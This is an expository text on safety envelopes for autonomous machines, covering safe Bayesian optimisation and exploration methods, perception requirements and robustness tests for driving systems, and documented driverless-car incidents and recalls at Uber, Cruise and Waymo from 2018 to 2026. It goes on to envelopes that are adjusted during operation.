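Suppose the seed is setting 0, the lower bound on its score is 5, the threshold is 3 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit. The score one unit away is therefore at least 5 − 2 = 3, so SafeOpt certifies every setting from −1 to 1. If the upper bound at setting 1 is 6, a good result there could extend the safe set as far as 2.5, so setting 1 is worth trying.

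Suppose trials at setting 1 raise the lower bound on its score to 4.5. SafeOpt can then certify settings up to 1.75. If the lower bound at 1.75 turns out to be 3.6, the safe set extends only to 2.05. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold, and measurement noise stops the set slightly short of the true boundary.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Bad electrode settings are often painful in this treatment. A standard optimiser soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings it could reach. The test somewhat favoured SafeOpt because the researchers had fitted its Gaussian process to these same experiments, and a doctor treating a new patient would not have that information.

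The safe set can grow much more slowly than the model improves. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the width of the model's prediction intervals fell by about 70 per cent over twelve rounds, but the certified set grew by only about 28 per cent. A machine can collect data only where it is allowed to operate, and that region expands only when the data reduce the model's uncertainty. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this process as naturally ending in an equilibrium, where the zone cannot expand and the model cannot become more certain.

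### How smooth is smooth enough

The certified range in the example depends on the limit of 2 per unit. If the score can actually change by 4 per unit, a setting one unit from the seed may have a score of only 1, and SafeOpt would still certify it.

SafeOpt's safety theorem needs a second number, *B*, which limits how complicated the score function can be (formally, a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). *B* determines how wide the confidence bounds in step 1 must be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that all earlier implementations they know of skip this calculation and use a fixed width, usually two standard deviations. These implementations therefore have no safety guarantee, and in numerical experiments the true function sometimes lay well outside the bounds. Calculating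 the width properly would not be enough, because Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to obtain *B* from ordinary engineering knowledge.

The LoSBO algorithm certifies settings as safe using only *L* and a limit on the measurement noise. If a setting's measured score is 5.5 and the noise never exceeds 0.5, the true score is at least 5, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose what to try next, so a poor model can lead to wasted trials but not unsafe ones. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies this approach to a safety-critical control problem in cars. Engineers can sometimes derive *L* from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee still fails if they get it wrong.

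Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate *B* from the measurements instead. Their software generates random functions that fit the measurements, calculates *B* for each, and picks a value near the top of the range. The result is a guarantee with two layers. With confidence 1 − κ, the probability that every trial is safe is at least

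(1 − γ)(1 − δ),

where γ allows for an error in the estimate of *B* and δ for measurement noise. If all three allowances are 5 per cent, the probability is about 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and the software needs at least 93 random functions in each round.

The proof assumes that the real function's *B* comes from the same distribution as the *B* values of the random functions. Engineers no longer have to guess *B*, but they have to assume that the real function resembles the ones their software generates, and a handful of measurements cannot confirm this. Unlike an initial guess, the estimate responds to new data.

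### Safe regions on the far side of a gap

SafeOpt may never find a safe region that is separated from its seed. Suppose the settings lie on a line, and the score falls below 3 at setting 4 and recovers at setting 6. The worst-case score at setting 4, calculated from any certified setting below it, cannot exceed the true score, so it is also below 3. Settings beyond 4 are farther away, so their worst-case scores are even lower. SafeOpt therefore cannot certify setting 6, even though it is safe. With several variables, it may be able to go around the unsafe settings.

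*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, shows this with a test function that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting overall is 14, in the second region. SafeOpt started in the first region, found the best setting there and never reached the second.

Engineers can cross such a gap with a safe seed on the other side or with information from elsewhere. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) model the new task together with data from a related one, such as a simulation or an earlier machine from the same production line. If the related data include safe results on both sides of a gap, the model's predictions may be certain enough to certify settings on the far side before anyone has tested the new machine near them. In their experiments, this method explored several separate safe regions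 and needed less new data than existing methods.

The old task has to be a good guide to the new one in conditions that nobody has checked. A simulator that matches the machine on the near side of a gap may be wrong on the far side, for instance if the gap is a resonance that changes how the machine vibrates.

### Exploring with a machine that moves

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a Mars rover has to drive between places and could roll into a crater it cannot climb out of. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) therefore certifies a place only if the rover can reach it over certified ground and get back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this idea to machines whose movements are partly random, and requires a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set.

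Murali and colleagues also make exploration much faster by replacing the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the weighted average takes the same time to update however many there are. Their method needs *L* but not *B*.

They tested it on a map of real Martian terrain, divided into a 40-by-40 grid, and counted slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method. The simulated rover never entered an unsafe cell, but it did once with the earlier method.

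The paper's other headline result is 1,979 certified safe cells, compared with 674 for the earlier method. This cannot be a count of different safe cells on this map, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The paper also reuses the value of *L* from an artificial test grid, so its safety theorem covers the Mars test only if the terrain happens to be that smooth.

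The rover in this test had an exact model of its own motion. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, drop that assumption and let the machine learn how it moves. Their software keeps a set of all the models that fit the data so far. Every plan must be safe under all of these models and take the machine somewhere informative under at least one of them.

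The machine collects useful data if it reaches its target. If it ends up somewhere else, the difference between its predicted and actual paths is also informative. The plan is safe in both cases. The machine must always be able to return to a known safe set, but it can keep exploring without returning first.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the machine stays safe and learns its own motion to a chosen accuracy in finite time. They demonstrate the method on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects. The proof still requires a safe starting set, known safety constraints and a value for *B*. They also state that a machine cannot discover a disconnected group of safe policies if it only executes safe ones.

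### What the controller needs from perception

Engineers also lack an adequate model of the neural networks that interpret camera images, but they can use an existing envelope S to specify what such a network must get right. Under Rueß and Burton's rule from the first section, the network's output must always fall within wp(controller)(S), the set of perceived situations in which the controller keeps the real car in S.

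Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its envelope begins 40 metres from the obstacle. The controller makes a decision ten times a second, and the car travels 2 metres between decisions, so it must brake whenever the true distance is below 42 metres. The engineers have programmed it to brake when the perceived distance is below 46 metres.

For any true distance from 40 to 42 metres, the network must then report less than 46. Overstating the distance by less than 4 metres therefore keeps the car within the envelope. Errors at greater distances do not affect this requirement, although reporting an obstacle as much too close would cause needless braking. Testers can therefore concentrate on overestimates between 40 and 42 metres, which average accuracy over thousands of images may not reveal.

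The requirement changes with the controller. If the engineers lower the 46-metre setting to 43 to reduce needless braking, the network must not overstate the distance by more than 1 metre. A network that they have shown to overstate it by up to 3 metres was good enough for the old controller but not for the new one.

Engineers can keep their old evidence about perception only if the new controller is safe for every perceived situation that was acceptable before:

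wp(old controller)(S) ⊆ wp(new controller)(S).

Rueß and Burton print the two sets in reverse, probably by mistake, since the change from 46 to 43 metres would satisfy the condition as they print it.

Showing that a network meets the requirement is much harder than writing the requirement down, because S includes every kind of obstacle, weather and lighting. Rueß and Burton suggest deriving test cases from the requirement or using it as an extra input when training the network.

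### Measuring a driving model's tolerance for noise

Some learned planners go directly from camera images to a path, so there is no perceived distance to check. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested one such planner, Alpamayo R1, by applying eight disturbances to the camera images in each of their clips, which gave 15,968 disturbed clips. Their noise limit was 50 for driving as a whole, but 70 in four of the six scenario types with enough data.

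The limits are uncertain in both directions. The researchers did not test noise above 70, so the four types may tolerate more. Some may also tolerate less, because the 95 per cent confidence interval is 10 to 70 for lane keeping, which is the whole range tested, and 50 to 70 for stop signals and intersections.

A limit of 70 has the strongest statistical support in right turns, where 97.5 per cent of the resampled datasets gave that limit. However, the data included only 40 clips of right turns, and noise appeared to make the planned path more accurate in them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this apparent improvement to the small sample.

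Tolerance to image noise may depend on how much precision a manoeuvre requires rather than on how complicated the scene is. A red light stands out even in a noisy image, but a car following another has to keep estimating the distance between them. If so, engineers cannot assume that a system will tolerate more noise in a simple-looking scene.

The same idea may explain why the scenarios that tolerate the most noise can have the worst failures. Small errors in lane keeping shift the path slightly, but a planner that misreads a stop signal may drive on when it should stop. The shares of severe failures given earlier, 11.8 per cent at stop signals and 2.9 per cent in lane keeping, cover only the roughly one-third of disturbed clips in which the model's written explanation changed. Across all disturbed clips of each type, the shares are about 2.9 per cent for stop signals and 0.8 per cent for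 lane keeping. The mismatch between tolerance and severity remains, but by this count intersections look slightly worse than stop signals, at 3.1 per cent.

Average error can also hide severe failures. When the explanation changed, the strongest noise moved the path by an average of 23.3 metres and extra brightness by 21.0 metres. These distances combine the shifts at 64 points along the path, so they do not mean the car would miss its lane by 20 metres. The averages are similar, but 7.5 per cent of the noise failures were in the two most severe groups, compared with 4.9 per cent of the brightness failures.

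Path error is only an indirect measure of harm. A planner that waits too long at an empty junction may have a large path error and hurt nobody, while a shift of half a metre towards a cyclist may be fatal. A test based on a safety envelope would check whether the car stays inside the envelope when it follows the disturbed path. This would require the positions of other road users as well as the recorded path.

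### An error probability and a proof

The braking formula that Kabra and colleagues derived for a train holds for every state that fits its equations. A statistical guarantee allows some failures even when all its assumptions are true. If an engineer sets SafeOpt's δ to 5 per cent, there may be a 5 per cent chance that at least one trial in the whole run is unsafe. If a maker tunes 1,000 machines separately, about 50 of them may be run at an unsafe setting. This may be acceptable if an unsafe setting blows a fuse, but not if it injures someone.

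Engineers can choose a much smaller δ with only a modest effect on the confidence bounds. In the formula that Murali and colleagues use, reducing δ from 5 per cent to one in a million on a grid of 400 cells widens the noise part of the bounds by less than 50 per cent. A tiny error probability is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe. It accounts for the chance that measurement noise is misleading, but a wrong value of *L* can make the machine unsafe however small δ is.

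A proof can also be about a statistical model. In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues used data from 266 wind-tunnel experiments at different speeds and angles to detect a stall from vibration sensors on a wing. Their envelope contains the sensor readings that a known flight state would plausibly produce and that can be used to classify the wing as stalled or not stalled with a chosen level of confidence. They checked properties of these envelopes with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

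Suppose readings average 10 in normal flight and 16 in a stall, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two states are equally likely. The engineers require a reading within two standard deviations of a known average and 99 per cent confidence in the classification. Readings from 8 to 12 then mean "no stall" and readings from 14 to 18 mean "stall". A reading of 13 is uncertain because both states are equally likely to produce it. A reading of 25 is far more likely in a stall than in normal flight, but neither state would plausibly produce it, so the sensor may be broken.

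Engineers can enlarge this envelope by accepting rarer readings or lower confidence, but they can prove less about it. The proof always assumes that the readings follow the distributions measured in the wind tunnel. If a damaged sensor reads 5 too low, that assumption is false, and readings in a stall average 11. The software will classify about 84 per cent of them as "no stall", and at a reading of 11 it will put the chance of a stall at about six in a million.

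Safe exploration has a similar weakness when the environment changes. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has calculated, so a setting it has certified as safe stays certified even if the machine wears out or the weather changes. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) compares SafeOpt with a version that allows for changes over time. At the three moments shown in one test, SafeOpt's certified sets included unsafe settings, while the other version's sets stayed inside the true safe region.

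A mismatch is easier to notice when it causes false alarms. Tiwari and colleagues expect many false alarms if their software learns a robot's normal behaviour on a road and the robot then drives on sand. Learning is fast enough for the robot to update its limits as it drives, but the engineers would have to be sure nobody was spoofing its sensors at the time.

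## What driverless fleets met outside their envelopes, 2018 to 2026

A safety envelope can stop being valid for four reasons: the operating context changes, the maker updates the system, somebody discovers a hazard, or people change their minds about how much risk is acceptable. All four have happened to driverless cars since 2018. In each case, the maker or a regulator could respond by improving the car, restricting where it drives, or both.

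### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a crash with a car that had an automated driving system. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, according to *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, which cites the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. The software failed to predict her path correctly, and the car did not slow down in time.

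The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was still about 110 metres away when it detected her. At that speed, the braking car from the first section needs 40 metres to stop, even with cautious assumptions about its brakes. The Uber car therefore had plenty of room to stop, but nothing applied the brakes in time.

The NTSB found that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid needless hard stops. The human operator, who was supposed to act as the fallback, was looking at a phone.

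This scenario was unknown and unsafe. Uber's engineers must have known that people cross roads between crosswalks, but they had not shown what the car would do when someone did. Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. It resumed that December at lower speeds, with two operators in each car, and it removed the one-second delay.

### The Cruise crash and the suspended permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave the robotaxi company Cruise a permit to deploy its cars commercially (California DMV, 2021). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. It braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. The software then lost track of her and moved the car towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

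Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a minor crash, and a place at the kerb was a reasonable backup set, but the manoeuvre to reach it was safe only if nobody was under the car. Cruise had not established what its fallback would do if somebody was, so this scenario was also unknown and unsafe.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 paper by Philip Koopman and William Widen, says Cruise tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. The paper objects that moving a car without first locating the pedestrian it has just hit is highly problematic. This seems right, since engineers can foresee that a pedestrian may end up under a car even if they don't foresee the first collision.

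The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay stopped after similar collisions. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Gates, school buses and floods

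Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has filed several recalls since 2025. It owns its fleet, so a recall usually means a software update and a public filing with NHTSA. The filings give Waymo's own account of each defect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, so they were in the known-unsafe region while the cars were still driving among them. Waymo finished installing improved software in December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025.

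The next recall involved Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. US drivers generally have to stop for these lights because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused the problem only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the school bus, so the car drove on.

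Waymo had not changed the rule about giving way, but its earlier evidence for that rule depended on the old predictions. The update therefore moved a condition that had seemed known safe into the unknown-unsafe region. Waymo learned of the first case from an event on 22 September and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents that November and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving.

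One later incident had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The report also records five other vehicles passing the same bus. The November software could not prevent this error because the car relied on a person's answer, which could be wrong.

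NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 to check whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, cites 19 violations reported by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

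On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that Waymo excluded "additional operating conditions" the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. The word "additional" suggests that Waymo had already excluded some flood risks but had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. This interim remedy only restricted use, so a car that met flood water despite the new limits would still have had the same defect.

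### The freeway closures

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. That month, California also greatly enlarged the company's permitted area, previously limited mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The cars would now meet conditions that had been rare or absent on their old routes.

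In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

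Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that freeway service began to resume on 25 June and was about to return to the Bay Area at the end of July.

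Waymo's cars kept having trouble with closures. The company recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

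California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

To end its California freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had no permanent fix by 30 November and that its interim remedy for 4,488 cars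 was to keep them off freeways.

The category "freeway construction zone" covers several conditions, including a sign on a ramp, a gap between cones and a lane that closed an hour ago. After an update, a car may handle the first two and still fail at the third. In June, Waymo evidently judged the whole group safe enough to resume service, but the autumn incidents showed that part of it was still unknown-unsafe.

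The second recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions until an obstruction blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

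### When stopping is the hazard

A driverless car that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar can block traffic. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September, one stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* suggests that the June robotaxis might have caused less disruption if they had found parking spaces before stopping.

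Emergency crews cannot always wait for an employee to arrive. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. These incidents delayed crews and distracted firefighters during emergencies, though Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person.

Many cars may also stop at once for the same reason, and a fallback that works for one car may fail when many need it together. One group lost communications when concertgoers elsewhere in the area overloaded the mobile network. The eWeek article *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 because they could not cope without traffic signals. Waymo said the cars could treat a dark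 signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm, and the blackout produced more requests than the assistants could answer quickly.

Makers cannot solve this with a general rule that cars should keep moving. Waymo's feature for staying out of the way of buses made its cars pass school buses, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while clearing the lane. Whether stopping is safe depends on who is behind or in front of the car and who may be under it.

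Regulations that California's DMV approved in April 2026 let emergency officials electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars stay or enter. The rules also let police cite companies for moving violations and require manufacturers to submit "a structured safety case" for a permit, California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reported.

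### Sorting the causes

The table sorts these events by the main reason the envelope had to change. The region given is the one the condition belonged to just before the event, as far as one can judge from the public record.

| Condition | Region beforehand | Main cause of change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk, Uber | Unknown unsafe | Hazard discovered | Restriction, then improvement |
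| Pedestrian under the car, Cruise | Unknown unsafe | Hazard discovered | Restriction and improvement |
| Chains and gates, Waymo | Known unsafe | Hazard discovered earlier | Improvement |
| Stopped school buses, Waymo | Apparently known safe | System updated | Improvement, now under review |
| Flooded fast roads, Waymo | Partly known unsafe | Hazard discovered | Restriction |
| Freeway construction in spring 2026, Waymo | Unknown unsafe | Context changed | Restriction, then improvement |
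| Closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, Waymo | Unknown unsafe, though Waymo had resumed service | Hazard discovered after a partial fix | Restriction |
| Officer hidden from view, Waymo | Unknown unsafe | Hazard discovered | Improvement |
| Cars blocking emergency crews, several companies | Known, but not grounds for a specific penalty | Acceptance criterion moved | New permit rules |

Some events have more than one cause. Construction zones mattered much more to Waymo's cars after the company began offering freeway rides, so a change of context exposed an existing hazard that engineers then had to discover. Restrictions came quickly, sometimes on the same day, while improvements took weeks or months and did not always work. Restricting first therefore makes sense for a maker, provided that the restriction doesn't leave cars stopped in the road.

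### The case for redefining safety

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that existing definitions of safety do not fit events like these. The main automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, engineers list hazards, reduce the risk from each, and presume a vehicle is safe when it enters production. The industry treats any defect that appears later as a mistake in development.

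Koopman and Widen object first that public roads are an *open environment*, in which no list of hazards is complete. SOTIF allows for incomplete specifications, but it still depends on engineers being able to make them complete enough before deployment. The second objection is that a car without a driver has to enforce its own operating limits, whereas a standard may classify an aircraft as safe within stated weather limits because a pilot will refuse to fly in a storm.

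California's rules reflect part of this second argument. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) requires the maker to declare the operational design domain and certify that its cars cannot drive autonomously in areas outside it. This is fairly easy for a city boundary but much harder for a closed lane, which lies inside the permitted area and may have been open that morning.

Presuming that a car is safe at release also works badly when its software keeps changing. Waymo's cars got the school-bus defect in one update and a remedy in another less than three months later. Koopman and Widen would call a system safe only if it meets all its *safety constraints*, the limits that the people affected set on its risk or other aspects of its behaviour. Safety engineering would have to keep the system within those constraints throughout its life, using evidence from service. Koopman and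 Widen would also count harms other than crashes, such as delaying an ambulance.

The proposal would make it easier to describe a blocked fire engine as a safety failure. It wouldn't show a maker which constraints are missing, so the unknown region would remain. It also doesn't specify who decides on the constraints or what happens when two of them conflict, as when clearing the way for a bus conflicted with waiting for its passengers.

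### What the overall crash rate shows

Waymo judges its safety mainly by comparison with human drivers. Fortune reported in November that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

The best reply to Koopman and Widen starts from these figures. A crash rate includes harm from every condition the cars met, even those no engineer had thought of, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of hazards. If a regulator takes robotaxis off the road, many passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash more often. Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, and a regulator who reacts to each alarming video may cause unfilmed injuries in human-driven cars.

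This is a strong argument for having the fleet at all, but it is weak evidence about any particular rare condition. Suppose comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have 270 and Waymo's cars would have about 49. Now suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual condition in which the cars are 100 times as dangerous as human drivers. Those 27,000 miles would add about three crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

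The average also describes past software on past routes. It covers miles driven through June, before the autumn incidents, and a single release introduced the school-bus defect. Koopman and Widen add that a fair human baseline is hard to find, and that Cruise, like Waymo, promoted its safety with this kind of comparison. A lower total may also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, for example from passengers to construction workers when a car drives through a work zone.

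Waymo points out that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, but eleven is too few to be reassuring. Assuming the incidents were independent, the zero-failure rule shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a collision in each such incident is below about 24 per cent.

The overall average is not enough to show whether the freeway bar prevents injuries. Suppose the fleet drove 2 million freeway miles during those weeks, with the same crash rates as above. Human drivers would have had two injury crashes, and Waymo's cars about 0.4 outside the closed lanes. The freeway service would then be more dangerous than human driving only if more than about one in seven closed-lane incidents injured someone. Eleven harmless incidents are too few to rule that out. They would also be likely if the true figure were one in a hundred, in which case the bar would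 cause more injuries than it prevented.

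## Adjusting the envelope during operation, 2018 to 2026

When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the company and a regulator set new limits, and engineers began working on new software. Since 2018, researchers have developed ways to change an envelope while the machine is operating, in some cases at every step. A machine needs this only if conditions change by more than its existing envelope allows for.

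### How much change a fixed envelope can absorb

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, worked out how to calculate this for machines with a finite number of states, such as a ticket gate or a medical pump. Their model of the environment lists every step that the surroundings, including a human operator, are expected to take. A *deviation* is a set of extra steps that are not on the list. The machine can absorb a deviation *d* if

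(*E* + *d*) ‖ *C* ⊨ *P*,

which means that the controller *C*, running in the environment *E* with the extra steps added, still always meets the safety requirement *P*. Only extra steps matter, because removing a step cannot make a safe system unsafe.

The envelope is the set of largest deviations the machine can tolerate. There may be several, as when a machine tolerates an operator who presses a key twice and one who skips a confirmation, but not one who does both. Combining these two limits is unsafe, whereas safe sets of states can always be combined.

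One case study is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for an electron beam, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and types "b" to fire. The X-ray beam is so concentrated that a part called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires it. The Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, both pass a standard safety check for this exact sequence of keys.

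The Therac-25 and Therac-20 differ when the nurse selects the electron beam by mistake, goes back with the up arrow and changes to X-rays. If the nurse then fires before the flattener has rotated into place, the Therac-25 delivers the unflattened beam. The Therac-20 has hardware interlocks that prevent this, and its calculated envelope is strictly larger. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the Therac-25 model so that once the "beam ready" message appears, its terminal ignores all keys until the flattener is in place. This gave it the same envelope as the Therac-20 without any new hardware.

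The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states and actions. An environment with five states and four actions has 100 possible steps, which can form about 10³⁰ different sets. The algorithm avoids checking every set, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. It also covers only the states and actions already in the model, so an engineer cannot use it to predict the effect of adding a new key to the keyboard.

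### Setting limits from current risk and capability

If conditions may change by more than a fixed envelope allows for, engineers can either shrink the envelope until it is safe in the worst case or let the machine adjust it. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design for the second option. The machine repeatedly monitors itself and its surroundings, assesses what it finds, chooses its limits and applies them.

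The assessment has two parts. *Dynamic risk assessment* estimates how likely and how severe harm would be in the current situation. *Dynamic capability assessment* determines what the machine can do to prevent that harm, given the current condition of its brakes, sensors and other equipment. A fault in a rear sensor, for example, may be tolerable on an empty road but not in dense traffic.

Schneider and colleagues suggest using the results to adjust the parameters of RSS, the safe-distance rules for cars. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the follower needs a gap of 39 metres if it can brake at 6 metres per second squared and 55 metres if it can brake only at 5. A maker that sets one fixed limit has to use the longer gap for every car if any of them might have the weaker brakes. With capability assessment, each car could keep the shorter gap until its own braking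 deteriorated.

Machines from different makers can also exchange information about their capabilities. The paper's example is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the baler carries a *conditional safety certificate*, which lists several guarantees and the conditions for each. It might allow 15 km/h if the tractor reliably prevents unintended acceleration, but only 5 km/h if the tractor's guarantee is weaker. When the farmer connects the two machines, software picks the best guarantee whose conditions are met.

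Safety experts check every entry in such a certificate beforehand, and the software that chooses between the entries needs only simple logic. Risk assessment is harder to verify because it may rely on a learned model to predict what other road users will do. It is an open question whether such a model can be assured to the same standard as ordinary software. Estimates of perception uncertainty are also a problem, because they are often so high that the machine would react to them too often.

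### Safety zones that follow people

Many workplaces have static safety zones where robots must always drive slowly. In 2024, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues at the institutes VTT in Finland and TNO in the Netherlands tested an alternative in simulation in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*. Robots crossed a square of 32 by 32 cells from side to side while pedestrians walked through a corridor 16 cells wide in the middle.

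Under the static rule, robots moved at half speed in the corridor even when it was empty. Under the dynamic rule, they moved at full speed everywhere but could not enter a 3-by-3 block of cells around each pedestrian. If a pedestrian walked close enough for the block to cover a robot, the robot could only move out of the block.

A single robot in an empty square completed an average of 15.8 trips in 1,000 time steps under the static rule. Without the slow corridor, an average trip takes about 41.5 steps, so the same robot could complete about 24. This gain of roughly 50 per cent shrank as pedestrians arrived. With about 25 pedestrians in the corridor, the two rules gave the same number of trips, and with more, the static rule was better. With larger blocks of 5 by 5 cells, the break-even point fell to about nine pedestrians. In both cases, the blocks would cover about 225 of the corridor's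 512 cells if none overlapped.

These results assume that the system always has everyone's current location. If it loses track of a pedestrian, it can block every cell the person might have reached. Under the simulation's rules for walking, six missed updates can increase the number of blocked cells from nine to 93. The robots still keep their distance from people, but a few lost signals could stop them all.

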